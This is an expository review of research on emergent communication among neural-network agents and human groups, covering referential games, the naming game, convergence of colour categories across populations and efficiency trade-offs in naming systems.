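Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a perfectly good code can group images arbitrarily. In their version of the game, the speaker sees only the target. With one randomly drawn distractor, a code is optimal if it minimises

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where *P(m)* is the share of images that get message *m*. The sum is smallest when the speaker uses all messages equally often. It contains nothing about which images share a message.

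Four equally common hues, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, can be divided between two messages in different ways. One code groups 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.9, while another groups 0.1 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.9. Under either code, the distractor gets the same message as the target half the time and the listener has to guess, so both codes succeed in 75% of games.

The orderly code is more accurate than the mixed one if the listener has to reproduce the hue instead of choosing between two. The listener's best guess is the average of the hues that share the message, which is off by 0.05 with the orderly code and by 0.35 with the mixed one. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that in this *reconstruction game*, under mild assumptions, images that share a message are always more alike on average than random images.

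The proof for the usual game assumes that the listener can learn any grouping, however odd, but real networks are less flexible. In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, images that shared a message varied less than images in random groups of the same sizes, by 18% when networks were trained to pick out a target image and by 48% when they were trained on reconstruction. The networks trained on reconstruction formed more orderly groups but picked the target out of 41 candidates only 32% of the time, compared with 62% for those trained to pick it.

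### Harder distractors and different views

A crude code works less well when the candidates look alike. When Omoto and Taniguchi tested their listener with 100 candidates, it found the target 96.6% of the time among random photographs but only 63.8% among the most similar ones. The messages were the same in both tests, so the first figure overstates their precision.

Training on similar distractors doesn't necessarily lead agents to form concepts, though. Kouwenhoven and colleagues took their distractors from the target's category, and their agents still drifted. The concept "dog" doesn't help an agent tell one dog from another, so the agent needs details of the picture.

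Distractors from other categories can make concepts more useful. In a test with handwritten digits, Ben Zion and colleagues always chose distractors that showed a different digit from the target. This improved the match between messages and digits, relative to random groups, by more than the usual game or reconstruction did. But the researchers needed the digits' labels to choose the distractors, so they built human categories into the game.

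Dessì and colleagues trained networks without labels by showing the speaker and the listener different versions of the same photograph, each cropped, recoloured and blurred at random. The networks learned to process images from scratch and had a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols. In each game, the listener had to pick out the speaker's photograph from among 127 distractors, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

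| Views in training | Vision network | Success on new photographs | Success on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Same | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Different | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Different | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% |

With different views, the agents could no longer communicate about noise. Their symbols also matched object categories better, although many stood for groups that English has no single word for, such as birds on branches or things that glow in the dark. When Dessì and colleagues used the speaker's vision network to classify objects, it was right about 60% of the time after training with different views and less than 5% of the time after training without them.

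The agents with the opaque code won more games on ordinary photographs, so anyone who judged the codes by that success would have picked the wrong one. Measuring the alignment between the agents would not have helped either, because Dessì and colleagues report that the similarity score between speaker and listener was at least 0.96 in all their set-ups.

The number of distractors seems to matter less than differing views in preventing the opaque code. With different views, success on noise stayed near chance whether the agents had trained with 1 distractor or 127. With identical views, even 127 distractors did not prevent the opaque code, except when Dessì and colleagues used the type of speaker that Bouchacourt and Baroni had tested, which sees the distractors as well as the target. Those agents failed on noise, but they also found the right photograph only 31% of the time. Dessì and colleagues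 do not explain this.

Altered copies of one photograph worked better than the entirely different photographs in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game. The agents in that game had a fixed vision network and only one distractor, so a crude comparison may have been enough. In both experiments, agents could rely only on what their two views had in common, which the designers chose. Cropping and recolouring change the pixels but usually leave the object recognisable.

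### When communication changes perception

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, gave agents different visual biases. Their pictures showed 64 kinds of objects, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The researchers first trained vision networks to recognise these objects. To create a colour bias, they gave the network partial credit for confusing objects of the same colour, which led it to represent those objects as more similar. They created size and shape biases in the same way.

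To find out what the messages were about, they measured how much uncertainty about an attribute *a* a message removes:

$$E(O_a,M)=1-\frac{H(O_a\mid M)}{H(O_a)}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a message narrows four equally likely colours to two, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, and *E* is 0.5. When both agents had the same bias, *E* averaged 0.87 for the attribute they were biased towards and 0.47 for the others. The agents still succeeded in 91–94% of games with two distractors. They could reach this level of success whether their code was mostly about colour, size or shape.

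The researchers then let the vision networks change during the game. An ordinary network, which was mainly sensitive to colour, became more sensitive to shape when its partner had a shape bias, and the two agents' representations grew more alike. The speaker influenced the listener more than the listener influenced the speaker. The main results were the same when agents took turns in both roles.

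Communication also brought the ordinary networks' representations closer to the objects' true attributes, rather than making them drift away. The similarity score between the two rose from 0.44 to between 0.52 and 0.57 on average, depending on the agent's role and whether the language was already fixed. But these agents were not learning from success alone, because they were still being trained to recognise all 64 objects while they played. When Ohmer and colleagues removed this training, agents still took on their partners' biases, but their representations as a whole no longer improved.

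## When does repeated interaction produce one shared language?

Two networks with fixed roles have only one speaker, but in a group, different speakers may use different words for the same thing. Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of ten networks that took turns as speaker and listener, and any two of them ended up using the same word for the same picture 94% of the time. In other groups, where half the agents only spoke and half only listened, the speakers agreed less than 2% of the time, yet communication was almost as successful.

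### Agreeing on a name

The simplest model of a group settling on a word is the *naming game*, which researchers have also had language models play. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, study a minimal version in which a group has to name one object. Every agent starts with an empty list of names. In each game, two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer:

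1. The speaker says a name picked at random from its list or, if the list is empty, makes one up.
2. If the hearer has this name on its list, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the name, the game fails, and the hearer adds it.

A run with four agents might go like this:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Name | Result | A | B | C | D | Names stored |
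|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | mipo (new) | Failure | mipo | mipo | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | C to D | lera (new) | Failure | mipo | mipo | lera | lera | 4 |
| 3 | B to C | mipo | Failure | mipo | mipo | lera, mipo | lera | 5 |
| 4 | D to A | lera | Failure | mipo, lera | mipo | lera, mipo | lera | 6 |
| 5 | C to A | lera | Success | lera | mipo | lera | lera | 4 |
| 6 | D to B | lera | Failure | lera | mipo, lera | lera | lera | 5 |
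| 7 | B to C | lera | Success | lera | lera | lera | lera | 4 |

Chance decided which name won. In game 5, both agents knew both names, and if C had said "mipo", three of the four agents would have been left with that name instead.

Large groups go through the same rise and fall. A group of *N* agents makes up about *N*/2 different names at the start. Almost every game then fails, and the names spread from list to list. Once the lists overlap enough, successful games begin to shorten them, names disappear, and the success rate rises quickly to 100%.

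Baronchelli and colleagues worked out how long this takes. Suppose each agent knows about *k* of the *N*/2 names when the lists are longest. The hearer then knows the speaker's name with probability 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one name to the total and a success removes about 2*k*, so the total stops growing when

$$1-\frac{2k}{N}=\frac{2k}{N}\times 2k$$

In a large group, this gives *k* ≈ √*N*/2, or about 50 names per agent in a group of 10,000. The chance of success at that point is 1/√*N*, or 1%. Consensus requires every agent to succeed at least once, which takes on the order of $N^{1.5}$ games, and the time to consensus grows at the same rate in simulations. A group four times as large therefore needs eight times as many games, or twice as many per agent.

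Many of these games are needed because so many names are in use. When groups started with only two names and could not add new ones, the number of games needed grew much more slowly, as *N* log *N*.

The naming game leaves out the uncertainty about meaning that made the colour study difficult. There is only one object, and both agents know that the name refers to it. With more objects, the agents would play a separate naming game for each, because the model assumes that nobody invents the same word for two things. Baronchelli and colleagues note that uncertainty about meaning becomes crucial in the guessing game and the category game, where one word could fit several things. The naming game therefore models how a group picks one of many words for a meaning that all its members already have, so it can't show whether talking makes meanings more alike. Success and agreement on words also can't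 diverge for long in this model, because a game succeeds only if the hearer already knows the word.

Even this simple agreement depends on the learning rule. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a variant in which agents who succeed with a name only sometimes delete their other names. If they do so too rarely, two or more names survive indefinitely. In another variant, only one of the two agents deletes names. Consensus takes about as long as usual if the hearer deletes them, and much longer if the speaker does. The speaker therefore doesn't need to find out whether the hearer understood, though Baronchelli thinks this holds only because no word in the game has two meanings.

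### Who talks to whom

So far, every agent could meet every other. Restricting who can talk to whom changes how quickly a group reaches consensus.

| Possible partners | Games to consensus | Effect of doubling the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $N^{1.5}$ | 2.8 times as many |
| Neighbours on a ring | $N^{3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Neighbours on a square grid | $N^{2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Contacts in an irregular network | about $N^{1.4}$ | 2.6 times as many |

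On a ring or a grid, agents keep meeting the same few neighbours, so small clusters soon agree on a name, but different clusters have different names. One name can replace another only as the borders between clusters drift. Most games succeed long before the group has a common word, because most agents talk to members of their own cluster. An observer who saw only the success rate would therefore conclude too early that the group shared a language. Irregular networks, which resemble human acquaintance networks, avoid this delay because they have shortcuts between distant agents.

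Some groups never reach consensus. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) studied agents that strengthen words but never delete or weaken them. Each agent gives every word a starting weight of 1 and chooses a word with probability proportional to the square of its weight. After each exchange, both agents add 1 to the weight of the word they used.

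In a group of 100,000 agents that could all meet one another, one of two words took over. On grids, the group settled into lasting patches that used different words. The same happened in random networks in which agents had two or three contacts on average, but not in those with ten. After many games, an agent's weights are so large that new experience hardly changes them. Occasionally replacing an agent with a new one, whose weights all start at 1, let the divided groups agree on one word. In the colour simulations, newcomers instead had to learn an existing language.

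### Listeners that learn every code

Two neural networks can understand each other without speaking the same language. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two agents half of an image. The agents exchanged messages, and then each had to choose the right caption from ten. To test whether an agent spoke the language it understood, the researchers had it play with a copy of itself.

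Agents trained as a pair did well with each other, but when each was paired with itself, success fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Each had developed its own language and learned to understand the other's. In groups of three to ten, agents did as well with themselves as with others, so they shared a language. This may be because listeners in such a group hear several speakers and would be confused if those speakers used the same message for different things.

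Increasing group size beyond three did not change the speed of learning. It took 150,000 to 200,000 games per agent for success to reach 75% on average. In the naming game, by contrast, the number of games needed per agent grows with group size. Graesser and colleagues also let two communities interact after each had developed its own language. The larger community's language became dominant, while communities of equal size formed a new and simpler language.

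*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports a similar result for three agents. After 10,000 episodes, they used signals the same way 98% of the time, and they recovered when a fourth agent joined. Early in training, the receiver did not do what the sender intended in 44% of their successes, but this share fell to 2%.

In other studies, which used separate speakers and listeners, larger groups gained little. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) compared groups of 1, 10 and 50 speaker–listener pairs in which listeners had to find a photograph among 1,024 candidates. Success on new photographs was 96.1%, 95.8% and 95.3% for general photographs, and 89.0%, 91.1% and 90.7% for faces. Success rose when speakers regularly copied the most successful speaker in a small sample, reaching 92.8% for faces with 50 pairs. These success rates don't measure whether the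 speakers used the same code.

*On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) measured how similar the speakers' messages were. When all agents learned at the same speed, their messages were fairly similar, but no more so in large groups than in small ones.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why larger groups may bring no benefit. The listeners in their model don't know who is speaking. A listener that has learned perfectly interprets a message *m* by combining what all its speakers use it for:

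$$\rho(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\sum_i \pi_i(m\mid x)}{\sum_y p(y)\sum_i \pi_i(m\mid y)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how common object *x* is, and $\pi_i(m\mid x)$ is the probability that speaker *i* uses *m* for it.

Suppose one speaker says "1" for cats and "2" for dogs, while another says "3" for cats and "4" for dogs. A listener that has learned all four words never makes a mistake, even though the speakers share no words. If the second speaker instead says "2" for cats and "3" for dogs, a listener that hears "2" has to guess, and success falls to 75%. To communicate successfully, speakers therefore need to avoid contradicting each other, but they don't need to use the same words. To the listener, a group of speakers is equivalent to one speaker with many synonyms, so adding speakers doesn't change what the group as a whole is learning to do.

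Speakers may still come to agree for other reasons, as they did to some extent in Rita and colleagues' work. But when they don't, agents that haven't trained with them may fail to understand them. Michel and colleagues arranged 20 agents in a ring. Each agent consisted of a speaker and a listener, which trained with each other and with those of its two neighbours. Agents understood 97% of their training partners' messages about photographs, but only 5% of messages from agents they had not trained with.

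People can use both private codes and a public language, partly because they know whom they are talking to. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) models this with agents that learn what each partner means by a word and infer from several partners what the community is likely to mean. In its simulation, different pairs first settled on different words for the same object, and network-wide conventions formed later.

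Studies by Michel and colleagues and by Rita and colleagues found that speakers agreed more when listeners adapted less. Michel and colleagues let each listener learn only from its own agent's speaker, but still rewarded speakers when their neighbours understood them. To be understood, a speaker therefore had to use words its neighbours already used. Agents in the ring then understood 96% of strangers' messages about photographs, but only 40% when the objects were lists of abstract attributes. Even for photographs, strangers' messages remained quite different, with similarity rising only from 0.22 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical.

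Rita and colleagues varied how fast agents learned. A fast listener learns whatever code a speaker happens to use, so the speaker has no reason to change it. A slow listener hardly changes, so the speakers who share it have to adapt and tend to arrive at similar codes. When the researchers gave every agent its own learning speed, agreement among speakers rose from low to almost perfect as the number of speakers grew from 2 to 20. They suggest that larger groups are more likely to include a few very slow listeners, which force the speakers to adapt. But the large groups did no better than a group of two speakers and two listeners with the best combination of speeds.

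### Agents that speak as they understand

A more direct remedy is to let every agent both speak and listen. Van Eecke and Beuls recommended this in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adding that agents should be able to say what they have learned to understand. Toquebiau and colleagues built networks that work this way.

Each agent has two small networks. One turns an object into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for each of 100 symbols. The agent compares an object with a symbol by multiplying their vectors number by number, adding up the products and dividing by 8, the square root of 64. As a listener, it picks the object most similar to the symbol it has heard. As a speaker, it also considers the other objects in the scene and gives each symbol *w* the score

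$$\delta(e_t,w)=sim(e_t,w)-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{sim(e_j,w)}$$

where $e_t$ is the target and the $e_j$ are the other objects. Suppose there is one other object. Symbol 7 has a similarity of 2.0 to the target and 1.9 to the other object, and symbol 9 has similarities of 1.2 and 0.1. Symbol 7 fits the target better, but its score is only 0.1, while symbol 9 scores 1.1. The agent will almost always say 9, because it sets the target apart. Agents that ignored the other objects were right only 38% of the time with ten faces to choose from, and no more often than chance with ten everyday photographs.

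The speaker follows the Reinforce rule, so it learns only from successful games, but the listener learns from every game because it finds out the target either way. The listener adjusts its vectors to make the symbol more likely to lead it to the target. The imitation objective counts for one fifth as much. After a failed game, only the listener adapts to its partner.

Even without imitation, listening affects how an agent speaks. If an agent learns that symbol 7 refers to a certain face, its vectors for the face and the symbol become more similar. It uses the same vectors when it speaks, so it becomes more likely to call that face 7. In a group with fixed roles, what the listeners learn can't spread this way because they never speak.

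Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of ten agents for 2 million games on four datasets. ColorReference has scenes of three colours, ManyNames has photographs of a target and one other object, CelebA has celebrity faces, and MSCOCO has everyday photographs. The table gives success and conventionality, in that order, as percentages averaged over ten runs, for scenes the agents had never seen.

| Dataset | Choices | Both roles, with imitation | Both roles, no imitation | Fixed roles |
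|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReference | 3 | 99.1 / 93.2 | 99.5 / 76.5 | 97.4 / 5.8 |
| ManyNames | 2 | 99.6 / 94.1 | 99.1 / 53.8 | 97.9 / 1.6 |
| CelebA | 10 | 97.4 / 82.7 | 98.6 / 68.4 | 88.5 / 13.8 |
| MSCOCO | 10 | 96.5 / 81.9 | 97.9 / 66.5 | 82.6 / 10.1 |

Comparing the second and third conditions shows the effect of role alternation, since neither uses imitation. On ManyNames, role alternation raised conventionality by 52 percentage points, and imitation added another 40. On the other datasets, role alternation had a far larger effect than imitation, which added only 14 to 17 points and slightly reduced success.

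On ManyNames, speakers with fixed roles agreed less often than chance would predict. Their groups needed about 20 symbols to cover 95% of what they said. If all five speakers had picked at random from the same 20 symbols, two of them would have matched about 5% of the time, but they matched 1.6% of the time. Groups that alternated roles and imitated needed four symbols. Five speakers with about four symbols each would account for the 20, so the fixed-role speakers had probably divided most of the symbols among themselves, like the speakers with no words in common in the example with cats and dogs.

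Such private codes require enough symbols for agents to use different ones. In fixed-role groups, conventionality was 80.5% when 10 symbols were available for the faces, 18.5% with 100, and 6.1% with 500. But with 10 symbols, the agents couldn't express all the distinctions they needed. The groups that alternated roles settled on 31 to 35 symbols whenever they had at least 35 available, and conventionality stayed above 81%.

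Differences in success don't explain the gap in conventionality. When the researchers trained both kinds of group on faces until they reached 95% success, conventionality was 74% with role alternation and imitation, and 16% with fixed roles. The fixed-role group also needed 20 million games to reach that level of success, while the other group needed 500,000. Adding imitation to fixed-role groups raised conventionality on faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%. With five times the weight on imitation, conventionality reached 33.8%, but success fell to 76.6%.

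Agents reached 54–76% conventionality without imitation, which is good evidence that they can largely agree on words without being explicitly instructed to copy one another. It is weaker evidence that feedback on success is enough, because listeners still learn the target after every failure. None of the comparisons withholds the target, so they can't show how much agents would still agree if listeners learned only whether they had been right.

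### Larger groups, changing partners and newcomers

Role alternation also worked in much larger groups. Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on ManyNames, for an average of 100,000 games per agent. Success was 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9%, while conventionality was 91.2%, 91.6% and 92.0%. Larger groups took longer to converge, but the slowdown was small compared with the naming game, where a group of 1,000 would need about ten times as many games per agent as a group of 10. This may be partly because the networks choose from a fixed set of 100 symbols, so a larger group doesn't start with more competing words.

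Frequent changes of partner help a group agree. Neural networks usually play a batch of games with one partner and then learn from the whole batch at once, so larger batches mean less frequent changes of partner. In groups of 100 agents whose games used faces, both success and conventionality fell as the batch size grew from 1 to 10, 100 and 500.

Batches delay learning and also keep the same two agents together for longer. To separate these effects, the researchers had agents stay with one partner for many games but learn after each game. Success again fell the longer partners stayed together, which suggests that agents were adapting to a particular partner rather than to the group. With 10 or 100 games per partner, these agents still did better than those that learned in batches, so learning after every game helped too.

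A common language is also easier for newcomers to learn. The researchers trained groups of 100 agents on colours, varying the weight on imitation between groups, and stopped when each group reached 95% success. They then added a new agent that only listened. It needed about 10,000 games on average to reach 95% success in groups trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in groups trained with the strongest imitation, whose languages were the most conventional. More conventional languages also had fewer symbols to learn, so agreement among speakers is probably not the only reason they were easier.

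### Same words, same categories?

Conventionality measures agreement on words, not on categories. Toquebiau and colleagues do not report how similar the agents' representations were, or where each agent drew the boundaries of a symbol's meaning. Their agents also all received the same numerical description of each picture, so they started with much in common.

The agreement on new pictures is still indirect evidence that the agents' categories were similar. They chose the same symbol, out of dozens, for faces they had never seen 83% of the time. If they had only memorised names for individual faces, they would have had no common name for a new one. They must have applied the symbols to similar ranges of faces, at least in the kinds of scenes they encountered.

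It is less clear what those ranges were. The researchers compared the symbols with human descriptions of the faces, though the agents never saw these descriptions. Symbol 93 was associated with being male, grey-haired and not young, and symbol 71 with smiling, youth and blond hair. Each symbol therefore covered a combination of features for which English has no single word. These associations also depend on the scene, because the researchers counted how much more often the target had a feature than the other faces did. In one game, an agent used symbol 93 to pick out an older man among younger people. The symbol might mean "old man" or "the oldest-looking man here", and two agents could agree on the word in this scene even if each meant something different by it.

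## Do separate populations arrive at the same categories?

In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (2021), Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola had people name unfamiliar shapes for each other, either in pairs or in groups of 50. Each pair ended up with labels that other pairs hardly ever used, but any two groups of 50 shared on average half of their combined vocabulary. The groups had no contact, so they can't have copied one another.

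Comparing separate populations helps to isolate the cause of shared categories. Within one population, members may agree because the task favours certain categories or because they have adapted to each other. Separate populations can't adapt to each other, so if their categories match, the match must come from something they have in common, such as their senses, task or learning rules.

Steels and Belpaeme's isolated colour-naming populations ended up with different categories, even though they had the same task, vision and learning rule. Success alone therefore did not fix the categories. To see why, suppose that hues form a circle, that agents see all hues equally well, and that three words divide the circle into equal parts. Moving all three boundaries by the same amount gives a system that works just as well, so feedback on success does not determine where the boundaries fall.

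### An eye that sees some hues more finely

Human languages have more in common than this freedom would suggest. Between 1976 and 1980, researchers for the World Color Survey collected the data on 110 unwritten languages that Webster and Kay used. They asked speakers to name 330 colour chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier later tested whether the colour terms of these languages cluster. They reduced each term to one representative point in the colour space CIE L\*a\*b\* and measured how far each point lay from the nearest one in every other language:

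$$D=\sum_{l,\,l^*}\;\sum_{c\in l}\;\min_{c^*\in l^*} d(c,c^*)$$

Here *l* and *l*\* are two languages, *c* and *c*\* are terms from each, and *d* is the distance between their points. A lower dispersion *D* means the languages are more alike.

Suppose one language has terms at 0.2 and 0.7 on a hue circle of length 1, and another has terms at 0.3 and 0.6. Each term is 0.1 from its nearest counterpart, so *D* is 0.4. If we rotate the second language's terms by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.8, *D* rises to 0.7. Kay and Regier made 1,000 randomly rotated versions of the survey data in a similar way. The average dispersion of the rotated versions was 1.14 times that of the real languages, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

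*Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) repeated the survey with simulated agents. The agents played the category game, in which the objects in a scene always differ by more than the smallest difference an agent can perceive. For people, this smallest difference depends on the hue. Agents in the "human worlds" had this uneven sensitivity, while in the "neutral worlds" the smallest difference was 0.0143 for every hue, the average of the human values. Each world contained 50 isolated populations of 50 agents.

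After about 10,000 games per agent, each population had settled on roughly 10 to 20 linguistic categories. The researchers used the centre of each category to represent it and calculated the dispersion, *D*, for each world. On average, *D* was about 1.14 times as high in the neutral worlds as in the human worlds, the same ratio that Kay and Regier had found.

The uneven sensitivity can explain why populations in the human worlds were more alike, but success can't, because agents in both kinds of world learned from the same feedback. Objects may lie closer together where the eye is sharper, so every population has to make finer distinctions in that part of the spectrum. But the effect is modest. Separate populations with human sensitivity could still end up with different categories, and the similarity showed up only in statistics over many populations.

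The exact match with the survey may be partly luck. The simulated colours varied only in hue, while the real chips also varied in lightness, and the two studies used different controls. Baronchelli and colleagues say their results stayed within 10% of Kay and Regier's when they changed the population size, the number of objects or the number of games. If that 10% margin applies to the ratio itself, the excess dispersion could range from 3% to 25%.

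Evidence from animals also suggests that vision only partly explains shared colour categories. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested macaques, whose visual system encodes colour in the same way as ours. The monkeys shared no colour categories, although one had a private category. Garside and colleagues infer that shared colour categories require something like language. But monkeys differ from people in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that language accounts for the difference.

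### How large groups amplify a slight preference

Guilbeault and colleagues recruited 1,480 people in the United States whose first language was English. They assigned them at random to 80 pairs or to groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50, with 15 groups of each size. The players had to talk about a series of 1,500 shapes, each of which changed smoothly into the next, so nothing in the series marked where one kind of shape ended and another began. Each round went as follows:

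1. The game matched two members of a group at random and showed both the same three shapes.
2. The speaker, who alone knew the target, typed a label of up to six characters.
3. The hearer picked a shape. Both players earned 10 cents if it was the target and lost 1 cent if it wasn't.

Everyone played at least 100 rounds and never saw the same shape twice, so reusing a label meant applying it to a new shape. Players didn't know how large their group was.

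To compare the vocabularies *A* and *B* of two groups, the researchers divided the number of labels in both by the number of different labels in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one group settled on "crab", "bunny" and "sumo" and another on "crab", "bunny" and "fan", *J* would be 2/4, or 50%. The average *J* was 6% for pairs, 35% for groups of 24 and 50% for groups of 50. Pairs that played for longer only became more fixed in their own choices, so a lack of time alone doesn't explain why they differed. The large groups also seemed to divide the series in similar places. The main test found no significant difference among the 15 groups of 50, which is weaker evidence of similarity than a direct measure would be.

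The researchers explain these results with a model of *critical mass*. A label spreads through a group once about a quarter of the members have come up with it independently. In a pair, one person is enough. In a group of 50, it takes 13. If each person independently thinks of one label for a shape, we can calculate how likely a label is to reach critical mass:

| Share of people who think of the label | Chance in a pair | Chance in a group of 50 |
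|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 78% |
| 20% | 36% | 19% |
| 5% | 10% | Almost zero |

The most popular label has a modest lead over the second most popular in a pair, and a large lead in a group of 50. A pair is unlikely to adopt any particular rare label, but there were very many rare labels among the nearly 5,000 that players introduced, so pairs often adopted a rare one, and different pairs adopted different ones.

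The model predicts that larger groups behave more predictably, even though their members bring in more ideas, and its predictions fitted the rise in similarity across the five group sizes. It also distinguishes how common a label is from how well it fits. Pairs often didn't adopt "crab" when someone suggested it, which is evidence against the idea that the label spread because it suits certain shapes so well.

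To test this further, Guilbeault and colleagues planted confederates in six new groups of 24. The confederates made up 37% of each group and used rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that most earlier groups had called "crab". Other players suggested "crab" in all six groups, but every group settled on "sumo", because players succeeded by using whichever label was already common enough. These groups' vocabularies were also more alike than those of ordinary groups of 24 (58% against 35%), because the researchers had planted the same labels in each.

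The large groups in the main experiment therefore converged because their members had similar ideas to begin with. They all spoke English and knew what crabs and bunnies look like. Agents that make up words from random syllables have no shared preferences, so a larger population should not lead them to the same words. They could still converge on categories if they shared a perceptual bias.

Language models can show the same effect of group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents had to agree on one of two words. The winning word was more predictable in larger groups, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Interaction can evidently reverse an individual preference as well as amplify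 it. For one pair of words, agents running Llama individually favoured one, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other.

### Balancing accuracy against complexity

Another explanation for similar categories doesn't depend on the human eye or on a common language. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, propose that languages compress what people perceive into words and trade the accuracy of those words against their complexity. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, write the quantity that an efficient system minimises as

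$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(U;W)$$

*W* is the word and *U* is the colour. *M* is the speaker's slightly fuzzy meaning, a probability distribution over colours centred on the one the speaker saw. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The first term is the system's *complexity*, or how much a word reveals about the speaker's meaning. *I*(*U*;*W*) is its *accuracy*, or how much a word reveals about the colour. The number β, which is at least 1, sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

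Take the hues 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 again, all equally common. Suppose that a speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of 60% and gives its close neighbour 40%. Four possible naming systems compare as follows:

| System | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four hues | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, neighbours together | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, neighbours apart | 1 | 0.03 |
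| Four words | 2 | 1.03 |

Both two-word systems have the same complexity, but the one that keeps neighbours together is far more accurate. Going from two words to four adds one bit of complexity and only 0.03 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 34.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour naming across languages is close to the best possible trade-off, and that differences in β account for much of the variation between languages. Populations under the same pressure might therefore develop similar categories without contact.

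But two populations could both name colours very efficiently and still have quite different categories. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems with three to ten colour terms each. They placed the category centres at random and made each colour most likely to get the name of the nearest centre. All these systems were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than human ones. Yet 38% of them were clearly unlike those of any language in the World Color Survey.

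### What keeps the networks' colour names simple?

Neural networks can reach efficient systems by playing games. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained pairs of agents that came close to the best trade-off. Chaabouni and colleagues then trained pairs of networks with success as the only training signal. The speaker saw one of the survey's 330 chips and sent one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. The listener chose between that chip and one distractor.

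The researchers analysed 60 runs in which the agents succeeded at least 95% of the time. The resulting colour names were nearly as efficient as possible, with a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits. The languages in the survey cover almost the same range, from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. But naming systems of similar complexity can have different categories, and the agents' categories differed in part from human ones.

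Chaabouni and colleagues examined whether the reward, the networks or the channel limited the complexity of the names. The reward did not favour simple names. At each of seven levels of difficulty, the best networks won 95–99% of their games, while naming systems that the researchers built with a clustering algorithm won every game. Those systems had a complexity of 3.1 to 5.4 bits, so the networks could have won more games with more complex names. When the distractors were more similar to the target, the names became somewhat more complex but stayed within the human range.

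Limited network capacity was not the cause either, because speakers with larger networks developed even simpler naming systems. The channel mattered most. Agents that could send only one distinct word at a time during training developed the simplest systems. When the Gumbel-Softmax method let agents blend words during training, their systems became more complex, and with the most blending they also became clearly less efficient.

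A channel of separate words doesn't always keep names simple, however. Carlsson and colleagues' networks also sent one word at a time, but when they learned only by playing together, their naming systems were often more complex than any in the survey. Complexity stayed within the human range only when new networks also had to learn the names from examples. The listener in this game chose from the full chart of colours and earned more the closer its choice was to the target. This rewarded fine distinctions more than the choice between two chips did in Chaabouni and colleagues' study, which may explain why the names were more complex.

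In other studies, researchers built the limit into the training objective. Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, introduced this approach. They developed it further in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), where agents maximise

$$\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(m\,\|\,\hat m)\right]-\lambda_C\,I(m;w)$$

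*R* is the reward for success. The second term penalises the difference between the speaker's meaning *m* and the listener's reconstruction of it, $\hat m$. The third penalises complexity, and the λs set each term's weight.

Tucker and colleagues measured how far each human language in the survey was from the agents' most similar colour-naming system, where 0 means identical. The average distance was 0.15 for agents trained on all three terms, but 0.42 and 0.38 for two types of agents trained without the last two. Part of this gap may come from the method of comparison. The researchers gradually raised the penalty on complexity, which gave the first group a wide range of systems and so more chances of a close match.

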